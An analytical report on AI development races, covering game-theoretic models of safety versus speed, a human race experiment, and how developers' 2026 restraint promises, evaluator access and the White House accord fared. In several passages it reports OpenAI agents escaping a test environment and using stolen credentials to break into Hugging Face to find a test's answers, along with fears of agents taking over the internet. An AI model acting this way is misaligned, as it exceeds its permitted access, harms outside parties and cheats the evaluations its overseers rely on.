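| 37.5% to 60% | Do the same as the rival | Assurance that the rival will be careful |
| Above 60% | Go carefully, whatever the rival does | Nothing more |

A developer needs less assurance that its rival will be careful when the danger is greater. At *h* = 40%, it should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to be careful. At *h* = 50%, a 20% likelihood is enough.

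Developers may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one thinks *h* is 50% and its rival thinks it is 15%. The rival will go fast whatever the other does. If the worried developer knows this, it will go fast too, because it expects 12.5 from going fast and 10 from going carefully. It will do so even though it estimates a 75% chance that the race ends in catastrophe.

The example is highly simplified. It has only two developers, which choose once and can't respond to each other. It assumes that careful development carries no risk and that the loser earns nothing. It also assumes that neither developer cares how its rival would handle the technology, though a real one might race because it thinks its rival would be more reckless. The example leaves out everyone else's losses from a catastrophe, which could be far larger than the prize.

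### What helps competitors hold back?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, wrote about this problem while working at OpenAI. By cooperation they mean that each developer keeps up an acceptable level of work on safety, security and social effects, and expects the others to do the same. The developers would still compete on everything else. Five conditions make this more likely, and four of them correspond to payoffs in the example at *h* = 15%:

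- Developers trust each other to be careful.
- They gain a lot if all of them are careful (the 50 each).
- A developer that is careful alone loses little (it gets 17).
- A developer that goes fast alone gains little (it gets 68).
- Everyone does badly if all of them race (the 36 each).

At this level of danger, even a developer that fully trusted its rival would go fast unless the reward for going fast alone fell from 68 to below 50. Askell and colleagues suggest joint research and opening more of AI development to oversight. Joint research could reduce what a developer gains by going ahead alone, while oversight mainly gives its rivals a reason to trust it.

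Leaders of the companies have said they would like to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. Signatories said competitive pressure prevented any developer from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

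These statements don't show how much help the companies would need to slow down. A developer that only wanted assurance would support a joint pause. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also support one, because it too would rather have 50 than 36, but it would go fast as soon as it could get away with it. Amodei's remark about enforcement suggests that he fears at least some rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma.

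### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

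A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the other teams. At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n* for *n* teams. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

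*se/μ = 1/n*, so *s = μ/(en)*, up to a maximum of 1.

Safety therefore falls when there are more teams or more enmity between them. It rises as skill matters more (a higher *μ*), because cutting corners then helps less.

The table gives the chance of a disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with *μ* = 2. At this value, differences in skill can be up to twice as large as the advantage gained by dropping all precautions.

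| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in this model, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay in front. A team with no information has to choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in.

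The results have exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then more likely to be highly capable, and highly capable teams take fewer risks. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can see a rival slow down and then do the same. The model is therefore not enough to conclude that developers should hide their progress from each other.

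### Watching what a rival does

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model a race in which each company can respond when the other stops. Two companies advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger depends on how far the leader has gone, and it ends when both have stopped. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by a certain point. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

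That safeguard can fail if a company would not learn until much too late that its rival had stopped. Both may then race until disaster strikes. Each would also prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has.

The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how likely each company thinks its rival is to ever stop. With low trust, the companies always race to disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

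Information about a rival's strength and information about its conduct can therefore have opposite effects. Developers might do best to prove that they have slowed down without revealing exactly how close they are to each other. Even proof of a slowdown can be counterproductive when trust is moderate, because it reduces what a company loses by waiting for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), lets the companies slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, while a company can develop its AI at any speed from 0 to 1. Danger arises only when the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. The companies can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing together at speed *g*.

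A company's profits grow at rate *α* with its own AI's capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. If *λ* is the effective danger of racing, the model gives three ranges much like those in the worked example:

- When *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race and can't sustain pacing.
- When *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
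- When *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can sustain pacing, and racing regardless of what happens is no longer a stable choice.

For instance, if *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The middle range is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so the more each company's progress hurts the other, the more often the outcome depends on expectations.

In the middle range, a company can't bring about pacing just by slowing down. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing afterwards. The leader earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing from the start, a small loss that a company seeking profit would still avoid.

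The companies can hold each other to a slower pace if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. But developers often use new models internally before releasing them, so a company could race in secret and have a lasting lead by the time its rival found out. In much of the middle range, the companies can keep to the slower pace only if each would detect the other's racing soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, could help by tracking internal models.

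The threat works partly because both companies in the model know exactly where the safe limit is. Real developers disagree about that, so one could sincerely think it was within the limit while its rival thought it had gone over and began to race.

### How much would one developer's restraint achieve?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much a single developer's restraint would reduce the danger. Gan models three developers during a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

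Each developer decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. It spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A slower developer reaches each level of capability later, when safety research has had longer to reduce the danger. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the future business of all three. Developer *n* tries to maximise

*U<sub>n</sub> = S × e<sup>−rT<sub>n</sub></sup> × (Πp<sub>n</sub> + B)*

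where *S* is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, *T<sub>n</sub>* is the number of months the developer takes and *r* is the monthly cost of waiting. *B* is the value of its ordinary business, *Π* is the value of a prize for commercial leadership, and *p<sub>n</sub>* is its chance of winning that prize. An earlier finish improves that chance, and a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

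| Case | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One developer slows down, two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Differs by developer | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

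If one developer slows down alone, risk falls by 18 percentage points, about 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Its rivals also slow down somewhat, rather than speeding up to take advantage, but most of the danger remains because they still cause it.

By Gan's formulas, a developer that slows down would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%.

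A voluntary promise by all three would not last either. Gan compares how much safer a further month of delay must make the industry before a developer will accept it. Under the common rule, the month has to reduce the accumulated danger by 0.25%, which covers the cost of waiting. For a racing developer the figure is

*Nr + κ(N − 1)π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

where *N* is the number of developers, *κ* measures how much an early finish improves the odds and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Two things raise the figure. Each developer bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and each month of delay hands its rivals a better chance at the prize. At the pace of the common rule, another month of delay gains only 0.25%, so each developer would want to speed up again.

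Devoting more compute to safety doesn't remove this incentive. If every developer raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the race would speed up until all the remaining compute went into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, won't slow the race.

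Publishing research could, in theory, slow the race. If every developer shared its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace the common rule allows. In practice, developers would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

Gan's predictions about the direction of change are more convincing than the percentages. The 18-month race and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research and sets *κ* to match. The model therefore shows how strong the competition for the prize would have to be for developers to race this hard, but not whether they do.

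The common rule is also extreme, since it would nearly halt capability research for most of six years. The calculation leaves out what developers earn from customers in the meantime. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, so coordination still helps but prevents much less harm.

### Do people race in this way?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested these ideas on people. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 completed the experiment, and the analysis covers 338 of them. They played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more money straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth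 and each later round. The leader at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

A player's risk of a setback rose with the share of their choices that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player who won or tied but suffered a setback lost everything they had earned in the race.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59 points. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect 61 points if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Racing was therefore harmless to the pair in the low-risk group but greatly lowered expected scores in the other groups.

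From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the low-risk group and 56% in each of the other two. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found practically no difference. They had also predicted that a person's willingness to gamble would matter, but it did not.

They then looked for other patterns in the data:

- A rival's last move was the best predictor. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do so were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either, that would raise the chance of an Unsafe choice from 50% to between 65% and 70%.
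- When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.048). It missed that standard when the researchers left participants' first-round choices out of the model (*p* = 0.113).

The paper's title is therefore too strong. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of position was even slightly in the opposite direction. There is much better evidence that participants responded to a rival's move. However, the researchers didn't predict this response, and they warn that it may not be causal because each choice depends on everything both players did before.

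The small difference in behaviour between the risk levels may also partly reflect who took part. The researchers added the low-risk group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

The experiment is weak evidence about companies. A company may be more careful than a person playing for £2, who has no board, customers, regulator or reputation to consider. But it may be less careful because it can pass much of the harm on to others, while the setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people choose Unsafe more often than they would have alone.

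It does support the idea that caution is hard to maintain against a rival who isn't cautious, though even that may not hold for every kind of player. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested leading language models on the same game and found that they followed more extreme strategies than people did.

### Is AI development really such a race?

The case for racing depends heavily on how much the winner gains. Askell and colleagues concede that companies entering a market late often do better than the first entrant, because they can learn from its research and mistakes. They also note that AI development may have no end point. The lead among today's developers changes often, which partly supports this.

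The result of the worked example depends heavily on how much speed improves a developer's chance of winning. If a fast developer beat a careful one 60% of the time instead of 80%, care would be the best choice whatever the rival did once *h* passed 20%, rather than 60%. With *h* at 15%, going fast against a careful rival would be worth 51 and care would be worth 50, so a small fine or the loss of a few customers could change the decision. In Gan's model, too, when an early finish matters half as much, racing developers spend only 8% of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

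But even a temporary lead can be valuable. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so a developer that fell six months behind could lose most of its sales. Askell and colleagues add that if AI progress became extremely rapid, the gaps between companies would probably widen. One company could then gain a lasting lead, even though the race looks endless today.

Another objection is that unsafe products are bad for business, because customers avoid them, victims sue and regulators step in. Competition may even push companies that sell similar products to spend too much on safety, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). But the evidence is mixed, and competition sometimes makes products less safe.

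Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models competing businesses that all buy the same AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. But the company that supplies the model may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of making the model safer. Anthropic and OpenAI are in the supplier's position, so the encouraging result about competition applies to their business customers and not to them. Tsoy also considers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

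A serious accident can make a developer stop without an agreement with its rivals. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Axios reported that Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. This counts against the view that no developer can slow down alone. But OpenAI paused after harm had occurred, and the race models are mainly about disasters that a developer can't recover from.

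Market pressure for safety is weakest for large disasters. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is before something goes wrong, and many of the victims may never have been customers. A company also can't pay more compensation than it has, so it has less reason to worry about damage beyond that amount. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

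Drug companies also race to market, yet they rarely compete by skimping on safety tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to strict approval rules, heavy liability and buyers who insist on proven medicines, and argues that AI largely lacks all three. The comparison shows that fierce competition doesn't have to lead to carelessness, but it also partly supports the race models, because the approval rules bind every drug company at once.

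For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest expected severity, and the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations took no new measures. Five risks stayed above 10% even if organisations took practical precautions, but competitive dynamics was not among them, which suggests that the experts thought the problem could be reduced. These estimates are opinions, and the survey counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, which is less than Anthropic alone has agreed to spend with Google.

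Even if racing harms the developers, it might benefit the public. Companies in a price war would all be better off if they stopped, but their customers would pay more. This is one reason antitrust law is wary of competitors that agree to hold back. Askell and colleagues reply that a price war doesn't endanger bystanders, while a race that cuts safety may. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' combined payoff. It leaves out the customers who would wait longer for better AI and the wider public that a catastrophe would harm. The best speed for the public could therefore be faster or slower than the speed the developers would choose together.

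## What has become of developers' public promises of restraint?

The leading AI developers have repeatedly promised to slow down, stop or accept outside checks if their models become too dangerous. The most demanding promises have not lasted well. Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause in February 2026, and in April OpenAI published a new statement of principles that omitted its promise to help a safer rival. Newer promises are mostly less demanding. Of these, Anthropic has most clearly kept its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

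The table lists the main promises. In every case, the company that made the promise can also change it.

| Promise | Condition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to success, and help it | OpenAI judges that the project qualifies | Not tested, and missing from its 2026 principles |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if its safeguards are inadequate | Since February 2026, Anthropic believes it has a significant lead | Changed |
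| OpenAI: pause development at "critical" risk | OpenAI judges that it has reached that level | Possibly tested in July 2026 |
| Anthropic, June 2026: slow down if rivals do | Every rival joins in | Not tested |
| Anthropic, September 2026: give outside evaluators employee-like access | None | Kept, with some limits |
| OpenAI, September 2026: do the same | None | Unclear |
| Six companies, September 2026: set up four layers of controls and audits | None | Too early to judge |
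| Anthropic, November 2026: wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | None, but Anthropic calls it an experiment | Too early to judge |

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was a non-profit research laboratory. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of developing AGI would become a race that left too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

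A developer that kept this promise would stop competing and put its staff and computers to work for a rival.

But only OpenAI can invoke the clause and decide how it applies. It wrote that a "typical" trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and that it would settle the details case by case. OpenAI would first have to conclude that a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was closer to AGI, and a company in a race has reason to doubt all three. Developers also rank differently on different tests, so more than one could claim to be ahead.

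OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited the clause as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. It also cited the cap on shareholders' returns, which OpenAI gave up when it restructured in 2025.

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that it no longer mentioned stepping aside. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". That could describe a joint pause, which is more realistic than one company working for another, but it is a forecast and does not commit OpenAI to anything.

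The principles don't mention the Charter, so they neither renew nor withdraw the promise. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles changed, but he gave no specific reason for leaving the clause out. He did observe that OpenAI had become a much larger force in the world. A company with investors, customers and huge compute commitments would find it far harder to stop competing than a small laboratory.

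### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company must have in place as its models become more capable. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't provide them. It dropped that promise in late February 2026, the same week it refused the Pentagon's terms. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported the reasons two Anthropic leaders gave.

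Jared Kaplan, who was responsible for the policy, said Anthropic had hoped its promise would lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had followed. He also argued that Anthropic needed to stay at the frontier to do useful safety research and to be believed when it called for regulation. Holding back Anthropic's dangerous models does little good if other developers release theirs anyway.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of policy, argued that the old commitments put pressure on staff to understate what a model could do, because a finding of high capability could force the company to stop. A softer promise might therefore produce more honest assessments. But that pressure is also a good reason to keep the strict promise and have someone outside the company do the assessment.

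Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, accepted that the argument about rivals made sense on its own terms but objected to the wording. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot" commit to some practices alone, and Hashim thought "will not" was more accurate. He concluded that voluntary commitments don't work.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, blames the companies for the race itself. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he said they had spent years stalling regulation when they could have pushed to turn their promises into law. Tegmark singled out Anthropic because it talked most about safety, but this is harsher than its record deserves, since it has supported some legislation.

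Anthropic still promises to delay a dangerous model, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to the revised policy quoted by Axios. Leads in this industry are short. The promise lapses when Anthropic believes a rival is close behind, and the same belief causes the leader to cut its precautions in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Anthropic may already have held back once while it was ahead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If his account is right, Anthropic gave up more through restraint than any other developer in 2026, and its decision fits the revised policy.

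### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Other developers put similar exit clauses in their safety frameworks before Anthropic did. These documents describe the dangers a company tests for and how it will respond. The table uses the 2025 versions for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Developer | How rivals affect its promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It need not delay a dangerous model once it believes it has no significant lead |
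| OpenAI | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Whether it follows its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | It counts a danger as critical only if its model would "uniquely" make the harm possible |

OpenAI set the most conditions for relaxing its own requirements. It promised first to confirm that the overall risk had really changed, to announce any change to its requirements publicly, and to check that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind gave no comparable procedure. Meta's requirements can lapse indirectly, because they apply only to unique dangers, and a danger stops being unique once a competitor's model can do the same thing.

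Such clauses have a sound rationale, but together they could let the least careful company set the standard. If one developer released a risky model, OpenAI could relax its requirements, and Google would have less reason to keep its own. Companies could instead make promises that reward care, for example by committing to match any rival that adopts stricter safeguards.

These frameworks have some legal force. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law therefore mainly stops a developer from quietly ignoring a promise it still publishes.

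*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Tony Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from court rules on sentencing software to the EU's AI Act. Rost describes developers' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that governs the most capable systems in practice. He also rates their design the weakest of the six, though the ratings are his judgement alone.

OpenAI has pledged that if a model reaches "critical" risk, the highest category in its framework, it will pause development until it has better controls. That pledge may have been tested in July 2026. In one of the break-ins OpenAI disclosed that month, two of its models used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,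 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought this might have crossed the critical threshold, though OpenAI had not confirmed that it did.

OpenAI nevertheless did much of what the pledge would have required. It shut down the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. By 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra, though a company can pause training and still release a model it has already trained. Without knowing whether OpenAI thought the pledge applied, outsiders can't tell whether it kept a promise or simply reacted sensibly to a break-in.

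### From a conditional offer to a joint statement

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that Claude was already writing most of the code merged into the company's own systems. It argued that the world had no way to deliberately slow AI development if it kept accelerating. It offered to slow its own development if its rivals verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

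That criticism is fair if even one important developer would race whatever the others did. The offer is more useful if developers would be careful once they were sure their rivals would be too. But Anthropic couldn't give its rivals much assurance unless they could check its conduct, and it couldn't check theirs.

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signers included Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind.

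The statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause, only the option of one later. The statement is therefore poor evidence of restraint, and no company can break it. It matters because senior people at four competing developers signed it, publicly agreeing that they lacked the means to stop safely.

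### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

By September the companies' leaders were discussing a slowdown more openly. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had told OpenAI's staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers. Amodei published an essay the next day.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet.

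He said that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models are far more revealing, and he thought that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
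2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including on how to verify them.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which is to let people watch. The essay proposes slowing down if others agree, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

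His rivals' replies were warm but committed them to little:

- Altman wrote that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. This was a clear promise, though without a date.
- Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities.
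- Hassabis endorsed the essay.

Musk's addition would remove much of the plan's value. A company can use a new model to build the next one without releasing it, and Amodei was mainly worried about that internal use. Holding back releases would protect the public from misuse, but the research race could continue at the same speed.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that competition was producing bad outcomes but thought Amodei was the wrong person to set the pace. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he doubted that the industry should police itself. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would suit the leader, but that motive would explain Altman's and Musk's support only if they thought that they were ahead or that the slowdown would never happen.

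Governments' early responses to the second and third steps were discouraging. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House did set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents that month.

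### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

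The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
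2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that these measures might later become law. But there are no penalties for breaking the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Besides public embarrassment, a company that broke the accord would mainly risk an action for deception by the Federal Trade Commission.

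The accord is weaker than Amodei's plan in two ways. It sets no limit on the pace of development, and an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy the third layer. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

The fourth layer will matter more at some companies than at others. Musk can choose a majority of SpaceX's board, and Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. A committee of directors who owe their seats to the chief executive may meet a formal test of independence and still find it hard to stop him from training a model. Anthropic's board depends less on its chief executive because an outside trust generally chooses most of its members.

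Opinions of the accord depended partly on what people expected the government to do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it in many ways as a step towards self-regulation but noted that it left questions open. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

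### Did the companies let the evaluators in?

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of the outside evaluator METR had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them.

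Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has the lowest of three levels and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic chooses all its evaluators, which limits their independence. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks.

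Under this arrangement, METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic's critics could use these findings, which suggest that the acceleration Amodei's plan was meant to control was already well under way in his own company.

OpenAI promised the same kind of access in September. Its progress is harder to judge because it has not described an arrangement as fully as Anthropic has.

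### Did anyone slow down?

The companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, Sonnet 5.5 six days later and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to GPT-6 in October. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

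None of these releases broke a promise, since Amodei had ruled out a halt and the accord did not mention speed. They also reveal little about the pace of research, because the companies had probably begun work on most of the models before September. But they show that none of the companies was willing to give up sales while the leaders discussed a slowdown.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the US non-profit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the February change to the pause promise and accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warned about.

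In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei defends Anthropic's approach as a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful developer pulls its competitors towards better practices. He says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi liked this effect but thought it was not worth Anthropic also drawing its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence.

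The essay also described new restraint. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

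Six weeks is a significant delay for a company that depends so heavily on its newest models. Tech Trenches objected that outsiders had never seen the original schedule, so they couldn't check the delay. It also found that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its registration statement of 26 October. This makes the essay less newsworthy, but it also makes the delay more believable, because false statements in that document carry legal liability.

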